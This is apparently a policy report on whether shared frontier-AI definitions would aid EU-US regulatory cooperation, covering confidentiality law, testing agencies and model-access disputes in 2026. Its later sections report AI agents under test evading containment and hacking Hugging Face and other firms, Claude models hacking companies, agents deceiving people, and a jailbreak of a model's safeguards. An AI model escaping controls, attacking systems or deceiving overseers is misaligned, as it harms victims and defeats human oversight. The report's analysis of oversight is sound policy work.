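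Testing the models that the filter selects also requires staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in August 2026, so the 165 models in the forecast would amount to more than four per person. Not all of these models will be on the EU market, and the Commission can leave much of the testing to the companies. Still, a filter that selects too many models gives officials less time for the dangerous ones. Officials could share the work with American testers, but only if the two sides trusted each other's tests, and a common compute threshold would not ensure that trust.

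Heim and Koessler recognise that regulators may need to combine compute with capability tests or the number of users. A rule based on spending would also cover small models from large companies. But a small company with a small but dangerous model could still fall below both the compute and spending thresholds. Regulators might learn about it only from a researcher, a voluntary test or an attack. If one authority found out first, it would be useful to warn the other, whether or not they defined frontier models the same way.

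## The view that legal powers matter more than shared terms

An authority that discovers a dangerous model can warn its counterpart across the Atlantic only if the law lets it disclose what it has learned. People who doubt the value of shared terms therefore expect authorities to cooperate when they are allowed to share information and have the power to act on it, whatever terms each side uses for the model.

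On this view, if the EU, the US federal government and California all adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but no law allowed their officials to exchange confidential documents, they would know that they supervised the same model, but none could send another its file on the model. If they instead kept their current thresholds and signed an agreement to share confidential information, an official could request a file by the model's name. The difference in thresholds would matter only if the other authority had never opened a file on that model.

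Few writers have made this argument directly about frontier AI, so most of it is inferred from the law. Some support comes from Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The review found that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. It defines frontier AI by capability and proposes five kinds of joint action, including coordinated safety tests and incident reporting, but not a common compute threshold.

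But the laws are better evidence than the review, which checked whether arrangements existed and not why they were missing. The review also relied on public information, so it would not have found a confidential agreement between two governments.

### What the Commission may send abroad

The technical documentation that a provider gives the Commission may contain trade secrets. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, require the Commission to treat this documentation according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, those rules protect business secrets, intellectual property, investigations, national security and classified information.

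Article 78 also allows officials to request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or use their powers, and they must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission therefore cannot collect or keep data on American models in case a foreign partner wants it later.

According to paragraph 5 of the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (those outside the EU) if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with any relevant international or trade agreements.

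None of these conditions depends on how the other country defines a frontier model. The Commission would need an arrangement to send a file on any model under paragraph 5, even if the two definitions matched exactly. It could then send an American regulator a file on a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even though no American compute threshold covers that model.

No such arrangement between the Commission and an American AI authority appears to be public. In April 2024 the EU and the United States announced a dialogue between the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), but it was meant for scientific exchange, and a dialogue does not by itself satisfy Article 78. Since 2007 the two sides have also had an agreement on how each protects the other's classified information. It does not oblige either side to share any, and a company's trade secrets are usually not classified.

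Even a signed arrangement with CAISI might not be enough, because paragraph 5 refers to "regulatory authorities" and CAISI does not regulate anyone. The definition of that phrase may matter more here than any other. A court could read the phrase broadly to include a public body that tests models, or it could decide that the EU legislature meant authorities with legal powers over companies. California's attorney general enforces a law on frontier models, but it is unclear whether a state authority counts as an authority of a third country.

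Paragraph 4 of the same article preserves the right of the Commission and national authorities to exchange information and send warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". This might also allow an urgent warning to Washington. The more natural reading is that it covers warnings within the EU, since paragraph 5 would have little purpose if officials could already send confidential material outside the EU without an arrangement.

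EU and US officials can discuss anything a company has published, and they can exchange its other documents if the company consents. Consent works well for a routine test report but is much less useful when the authorities suspect the company of concealing something.

Companies can also use secrecy rules to withhold more than legislators intended by claiming that ordinary information is a trade secret. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes trade-secret claims as a real difficulty in enforcing the AI Act. The EU and the US could reduce this problem by agreeing on a shared definition of what companies may keep confidential in a safety document, which would be separate from a shared definition of a frontier model.

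### What American officials may disclose

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, forbids federal employees to reveal trade secrets and similar business information "to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to one year.

The Supreme Court explained in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that an agency regulation can authorise disclosure only if Congress has given the agency the power to make such a rule. A memorandum between CAISI and the AI Office would therefore probably not protect an official who sent a developer's secrets to Brussels. The developer's consent or a statute expressly allowing the exchange would be safer.

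The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions, including one for classified records and one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

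These exemptions matter to the Commission because a rival company or a journalist could ask an American agency for documents the Commission had sent it. If the exemptions did not cover those documents, the United States could hardly guarantee an adequate level of confidentiality. American officials could have a similar concern about the EU's rules on public access to documents, which protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure.

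The AI Office could file its own request under the American act, but the same exemptions would apply. The act also bars intelligence agencies from releasing records to foreign governments that request them under it. The AI Office therefore couldn't use the act to get records from the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered frontier models.

Classified results are even harder to share, because a foreign government can receive them only if the responsible American agency approves the release. The 2007 agreement would protect the results once they reached the EU, but the agency would still decide whether to send them. Lowering California's compute threshold or raising the EU's would not declassify any test results.

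### CAISI's agreements with developers

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models the public had never used.

According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. Experts from other parts of the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some tests can take place in classified settings. The announcement refers to "information-sharing" but gives no confidentiality terms and does not mention foreign authorities.

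A company that lends the government an unreleased model without safeguards will presumably insist on strictly limiting who sees the results. If its agreement forbids disclosure outside the US government, CAISI would need the company's permission to share a result with EU regulators. CAISI would also have a practical reason to comply, since a developer that lost trust in it could stop providing models.

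Technical methods might reduce the need to exchange secrets. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. If such methods work, the AI Office might one day test a model in the United States with its own questions, without copying the model or revealing the questions to the developer. The developer would still have to agree to the test or be legally required to allow it.

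### Reports to California

Under California's S.B. 53, members of the public cannot use the state's public-records law to obtain the incident reports and internal risk assessments that developers send to the state. The attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

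Foreign governments are not on that list. The law does not expressly forbid California from sending a report to the AI Office, so this might be allowed, but a cautious official would probably treat the list as complete. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding foreign regulators that offer equivalent protection, without changing the 10^26 threshold.

The AI Office will not need permission to read the annual report on critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027. The report will contain only combined, anonymous information. It may help European officials notice a pattern, but they will not be able to use it to identify a dangerous model in time to stop an attack.

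### The Commission's powers over an American provider

A Californian company might sell access to a model in Europe while keeping its staff, computers and model weights (the file of trained parameters) in the United States. It can't avoid the AI Act just by placing development and sales in separate subsidiaries because, according to Oxford Law Blogs, the act's application depends on who actually controls the model.

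The company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers the model there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and gives the AI Office information on reasoned request. Officials can send compliance questions to the representative instead of the company. A representative that has reason to think the company is breaking the act must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

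The Commission therefore has a contact and a set of documents in the EU. But the representative does not have to hold the model's weights, and the act's fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models apply to providers. A small firm in Dublin acting as representative cannot make a company in San Francisco change how it trains a model.

#### Requests for information

The Commission can ask the provider for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). A formal request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

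Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in late August 2026. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The provider's location makes little difference to this power, because a company can send documents from anywhere, but it matters more when the Commission wants to check the company's answer. The Commission can interview company staff, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, but it cannot compel an employee in California to attend. It also cannot search an office there without help from American authorities. A whistleblower might provide the missing information, and the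 Commission has set up a confidential channel for tech workers.

#### Evaluations

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* (2024). The act lets it demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

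If the AI Office tests a model through an interface, the weights can stay in the United States, but the company controls the connection. The office would therefore need proof that it was testing the version European customers use, with the same safeguards, rather than one the company had prepared for the test.

The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These could give it more control over tests, but to run a closed model there, the Commission would need either the weights or a secure connection to the company's computers.

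#### Corrective measures

If the Commission has serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk after an evaluation, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. The provider can also offer to do so during a structured dialogue, and under Article 93 the Commission may then make the provider's commitments binding and close the case.

Commitments can affect work outside Europe. For example, a provider might promise to restrict which employees can copy its weights from a data centre in Texas. The Commission would have no right to send an inspector there, but it could ask for access records or an independent auditor's report. If the provider broke the promise, the Commission could punish it through its European business.

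#### Market restrictions

The Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This power depends least on American help, because it concerns sales in the EU. A provider ordered to withdraw a model would have to stop offering it to European customers even if all its servers were in the United States.

The restriction would not stop the company from training the model further or selling it elsewhere. An open-weight model is harder to remove, because Europeans who have downloaded it can keep using their copies. The Commission might also hesitate to restrict a model that European banks or hospitals use to find weaknesses in their systems.

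#### Fines

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Under EU treaty law, the Commission's fines can be enforced through the courts of the member states. American courts traditionally do not collect fines for foreign governments, so a company that refused to pay would mainly risk its assets and income in Europe. That risk is often enough to make a company comply. Etailment reports that the Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, and that Google later stopped favouring its own services in search results. A young AI company with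 little European revenue might prefer to leave the European market.

These powers give the sceptics a good argument, because the Commission can do a lot to regulate an American company without any agreement with the US government. They also weaken the case for cooperation in routine enforcement. The AI Office needs American help mainly to verify a company's answers, examine what happens inside its data centres, and reach models the company does not offer in Europe.

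### American authorities that might help

No American authority has a matching set of powers over frontier models. CAISI cannot fine a company, remove a model from the market, or order a developer to hand over documents. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI still lacked permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have written it into law.

CAISI's instructions are another obstacle. The administration renamed the institute in June 2025 and gave it new tasks, which included making voluntary agreements with developers and resisting what the administration considers overreach by foreign regulators, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A request for help with an AI Act investigation could fall under either task, because CAISI might see a shared safety problem while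 its superiors saw a foreign regulator pursuing an American company.

#### CAISI in late 2026

By November 2026, CAISI had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). One director had lost the job within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as NDTV reported in *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

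The centre had also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This matters for cooperation because the AI Office could use a published evaluation without a confidentiality arrangement. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, but others thought closer ties to the president might bring it more money and influence.

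CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. As Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* notes, the order kept the existing statutory definition for now and asked for a proposal for a new one. The change in terms gave the center no power to demand information from a developer.

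That may change. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A federal duty to report incidents would give an American agency information it could share with Europe, if the law allowed it.

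#### Courts and the Federal Trade Commission

Federal courts can already help foreign authorities collect evidence. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, a district court may order a person in its district to give testimony or documents for use in a proceeding before a foreign tribunal. In *Intel Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court decided that the European Commission counted as a tribunal when it investigated a competition complaint.

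The AI Office could argue that its own investigations qualify for the same reason. The court would not need to ask whether the model exceeded 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But judges may refuse such requests, and the route is too slow for an emergency. In the Intel case, the Commission told the Supreme Court that it did not want the help, partly because companies might use American courts to get around its rules on access to files.

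The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has broader authority to help. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets it share confidential material with foreign law-enforcement agencies and use its investigative powers on their behalf. The foreign case must involve fraud, deception or practices substantially similar to those that American consumer law forbids.

The FTC's law supports the sceptics, since Congress gave the agency a specific power to share files. But it also requires a form of shared definition, because the foreign and American rules must forbid similar conduct. A false claim about a model's safety might meet that test, because it could deceive customers in both places, but a failure to notify the European Commission about training compute probably would not. A common compute threshold would not meet the test either if only one side made it unlawful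 to ignore the threshold.

### Limits on agreements by American states

California has the strongest state authority the AI Office could deal with, but its powers are narrower than the Commission's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of S.B. 53. The law does not let the state order a developer to withdraw a model or to give officials access to it for testing.

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. In cases about agreements between states, the Supreme Court has read the consent requirement narrowly, applying it only to agreements that increase state power at the expense of the federal government.

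California linked its market for greenhouse-gas permits to that of the Canadian province of Quebec. The first Trump administration sued over the agreement, but a federal district court ruled for California in 2020. An informal promise to exchange incident reports with the AI Office would probably transfer less power than a joint market, so the ruling supports the view that California could make one.

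In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War. The majority held that the law interfered with the president's policy of settling claims on these policies through diplomacy. A president who objected to European regulation of American AI companies could use a similar argument against an agreement between California and the EU to share information.

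The federal government could also use federal law to challenge state AI laws in court, which it already has a task force to do, or to classify some of the information concerned. California might therefore limit itself to technical talks and public documents. These would have some value, but neither requires a common threshold.

### Where the definition is part of the power

Legal powers depend partly on definitions, so the sceptics' view goes too far if it treats the two as separate. The Commission can impose the upper tier's duties only on providers whose models the AI Act places in that tier. California has no right to an incident report on a model below its threshold, so it would probably have no report to send to the AI Office even if a confidentiality agreement allowed sharing.

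How a law defines the models it covers can determine whether an authority has any information about a model, and confidentiality law determines whether the authority may share it. Confidentiality rules are the bigger obstacle for the largest models, which exceed both the EU and US thresholds. For models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, differing definitions can also prevent cooperation.

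Legal permission does not guarantee sharing either, because most of the laws that permit it do not require it. The White House's limits on foreign access to models suggest that an American official who could lawfully send a result to Brussels might still be ordered not to. Authorities also sometimes cooperate with very little law to support it, as they did when they jointly tested Meta's openly available Llama model.

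The obstacle also depends on what information an authority wants. In the table, "law" means that the law does not permit someone to provide the information or does not require them to. "Secrecy" means that the information is protected for business or national-security reasons, and "definition" means that differences in scope or terms leave one authority without a file or make the file hard to use. A shared compute definition would help most with compute figures. Common terms for incidents would help with incident reports, but the authorities would still need permission to exchange them.

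| Information | Main obstacle | Law | Secrecy | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute figure | Law and definition | Article 78 limits disclosure by the Commission; no general federal reporting duty in the US | A breakdown by stage may reveal trade secrets | Different thresholds and counting rules |
| Safety framework | Secrecy | None for published text; Article 78 for confidential versions | Companies may redact sensitive parts | Minor, because the largest developers write similar documents |
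| Test result | Secrecy | No known arrangement under Article 78; Trade Secrets Act in the US | Agreements with developers; classification | Minor for a named model, though test methods may differ |
| Incident report | Law | Article 78 in the EU; no mention of foreign recipients in California's law | Reports may reveal weaknesses that attackers could use | The EU and California define reportable incidents differently |
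| Model weights | Secrecy | No routine duty to give authorities a copy | High commercial value and risk of theft | None once the authorities have identified the model |

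## Does political permission decide access? US restrictions on frontier models in 2026

Between May and October 2026, foreign testers gained, lost and regained access to American frontier models. The compute thresholds in the AI Act and the state laws stayed the same throughout, so they cannot explain these changes in access. Decisions by the US government and the AI companies are a better explanation.

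### The Commission asks for access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models for the British government, was the only European public body that had tested Anthropic's Mythos directly when the European Commission began asking about it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access. OpenAI had offered the Commission its new GPT-5.5 Cyber without being pressed. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer but said the EU had not decided who would use the model. He named the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as candidates.

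So the two companies treated the same regulator differently before Washington had restricted either of them. Regnier also warned Anthropic that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic invited the Commission to arrange access to Mythos for ENISA, rather than waiting for August, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA could not start immediately because the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the two sides also had to agree on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European officials used Mythos.

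### The directive of 12 June

The US government intervened during these talks. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had developed Fable to offer Mythos's capabilities to the public. The directive applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for every customer.

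Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security without giving details. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department about such weaknesses, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

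Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

The restrictions lasted 18 days. In the last week of June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic promised to add software to detect and block harmful cyber requests, give the US government access to models before release, and share information about jailbreaks and misuse.

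OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not object to extensive safety testing but did not like "the government picking the customers".

Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argued that the directive damaged the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad, because it gave other governments a reason to want systems that Washington could not switch off. A week after the restrictions ended, the Commission presented a strategy for securing access to advanced models, which included a plan for the EU's own testing mechanism in 2027.

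### A testing framework that nobody outside can read

In August agencies finished designing the voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409, but the White House had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

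The last question matters most to the AI Office. If the framework limits foreign sharing, a company that joined it might have to choose between keeping to its understanding with Washington and complying with a formal demand from Brussels. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". After the June directive, a developer had reason to fear the consequences of refusing a request.

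Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the test questions classified but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the government is reviewing their models. A published compute threshold would also help the AI Office. European officials who knew a model's total compute could tell whether it was probably under review in Washington and plan for a delay, although they would still need permission to see the test results.

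### Britain loses early access and gets it back

In September Anthropic offered its next version, Mythos 5.1, only to a group of American organisations, and AISI did not receive it. On 24 September Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a Politico report that helped to explain why. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

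The request concerned the order of testing and did not rule out British tests altogether. That month, AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more American and international partners access to Mythos 5.1.

Britain could do little except lobby. Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) their models voluntarily, so it had no legal right to insist on access. The British and American institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, but that agreement, which AISI described as a landmark, did not stop the White House from asking the companies to wait.

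On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping bring ministers and technology executives together. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. The public account of the reversal therefore comes mainly from the British side.

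When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. His announcement was about Britain and included no similar assurance for the EU.

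### What the AI Office has received since May

The EU's confirmed access to models in 2026 went to ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, which can look for weaknesses in European systems but does not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5. *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (Business Standard, 2026) says the agency did not have Mythos 5.1.

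OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office some documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. There is no public report that the office has tested an unreleased American model itself or used its power to compel access to one. It may have done so confidentially, and ENISA may share its findings with the office.

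American restrictions explain only part of the delay over Mythos. ENISA was testing the model 104 days after the San Francisco meeting, and the June directive was in force for 18 of those days. Bloomberg reported that the status of foreign institutions remained uncertain even after the government eased the restrictions, so the US government's effect probably lasted longer than the directive. But in early July, after the directive was lifted, the Commission and Anthropic were still negotiating the conditions for the tests, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026).

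In June the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) objected that ENISA had spent weeks "petitioning a private American lab" to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure. CEPS wanted the AI Office to be able to evaluate a model's offensive cyber abilities without relying on developers' statements. The office would need more expertise and secure computers to do this, which a common definition would not provide.

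### How far the events support the sceptics

None of the changes in access required EU and US authorities to agree on what a frontier model was.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Offer of Mythos to ENISA | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Bar on foreign nationals' use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Commerce Department | Binding |
| 30 June | End of the bar | Commerce Department | Binding |
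| By 10 September | ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission | Voluntary |
| September | Delay of AISI's access until US review | White House, by request to developers | None known |
| October | Return of AISI's early access | US government, by British and press accounts | None known |

The June directive named two models, so the Commerce Department could have sent the same letter even if the EU and the United States had both used a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This is good evidence that shared terms do not guarantee access.

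It is weaker evidence that shared terms make no difference. The EU and the United States never had a common definition in 2026, so nobody could observe how officials would have behaved with one. A secret definition may also have mattered. The US official who explained the September request to Politico called it the policy for "every new frontier model", and the unpublished framework may define which models those are.

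The June restriction fits the argument that powers matter more than definitions, because the government used a binding legal power. The September restriction supports that argument less clearly, because a request was apparently enough, although Anthropic had been subject to the June directive and may have expected another if it refused.

The British case is also an imperfect guide to the EU. Britain has no compute threshold in law and depends on developers' goodwill, whereas the Commission has been able to demand access to models since August. If the White House had made the same request about the AI Office, a developer that followed it could have been fined by the EU. If the United States had issued a binding directive instead, the developer would have faced conflicting laws.

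The developer could avoid that conflict by keeping the model out of Europe. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission arguably had no power over that version. An American restriction can therefore keep a model outside the AI Office's authority even if its training compute is far above the EU threshold.

The Commission also does not need a copy of a model to enforce the AI Act by demanding documents. It sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the same months as the dispute over AISI, and there is no public sign that the US government blocked the companies' replies. The events of 2026 show that the US government can control who tests an American model, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop the Commission from enforcing the AI Act against the company that made it.

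### Why the two governments disagree

The American security argument seems reasonable. A model that finds software vulnerabilities gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, so the US government wants time to secure its own systems before partners receive the model. Each additional testing site also increases the risk that someone will steal or misuse the model. When a journalist asked in May how the EU would protect a model it received, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics.

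The administration also objects to foreign regulation of American companies. Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September that he would argue for European cooperation with the United States on AI. He added that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could no longer outpace China, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

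European officials could reduce the security concern by building a secure test facility and signing a confidentiality arrangement. They could do much less about the objection to regulation, and a shared compute threshold might strengthen it. An American official who opposes the AI Act may not want US law to adopt the category the act uses to impose duties on American companies.

In its July strategy, the Commission complains that non-European companies and governments increasingly decide who may use the models with the strongest cyber abilities. It accepts that security can justify restrictions, but objects that the criteria are rarely transparent. European hospitals, banks and public bodies need these models to find their own weaknesses before attackers with similar models do. The Commission and ENISA plan to write access criteria for EU institutions, companies and operators of critical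 infrastructure, along with contingency measures in case a developer restricts or withdraws access.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also disputes that regulation holds back innovation. She argued in Brussels on 29 September that well-designed rules help it by increasing people's trust in the technology, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին* (2026). She pointed to AI agents that escaped their test environments, installed malicious code and deceived people that summer.

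### The push for a global agreement

Virkkunen said at the same event that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement on AI safety despite American opposition. The week before, Finland and Norway had proposed an international body to oversee AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries and the EU. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

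EU officials became more hopeful after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. The win was partly due to voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but did not expect quick results. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

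Campaigners want EU leaders to support a different institution, a Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed. In an open letter, also summarised by Uuk, they ask the EU to develop its own capacity to verify the compute use and test results that companies report. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

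As reported, none of these proposals depends on a common compute threshold, but any new body would need a rule for which models to cover, and a threshold could serve as that rule. The body would also need the United States to take part, since most of the models in question are American.

The new Congress could help by passing a law that lets American testers share results with foreign authorities. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. He still controls the agencies that issued the June directive and the September request, so they could change access again for the next model without a vote in Congress.

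## Would shared terms have changed the response to the July 2026 Hugging Face breach?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data sets for developers worldwide. The EU and California already had rules on reporting AI incidents. Those rules differ in their compute thresholds, what they count as an incident, and how they treat unreleased models, and the breach shows which of these differences matters in practice.

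### Who disclosed what, and when

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised Hugging Face's systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. The models also reached other organisations' systems.

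Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its technical report, and announced this the next day. On 26 August it published the report, alongside independent ones by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

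The European Commission apparently knew about the Hugging Face breach before the public did. On 30 July Anthropic admitted that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during tests. The next day, Commission officials said both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before publication, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the Commission heard about the Hugging Face breach within about a day of OpenAI discovering its own role. The companies' early notice to the Commission was not yet public when Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted an association of small European technology firms complaining that Europe's response had been "silence".

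### What counts as an incident

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
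- serious harm to property or the environment.

Unlike this definition, the Code of Practice mentions hacking. It also sets deadlines, which start when a company learns that its model was involved.

California uses the term "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute includes a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

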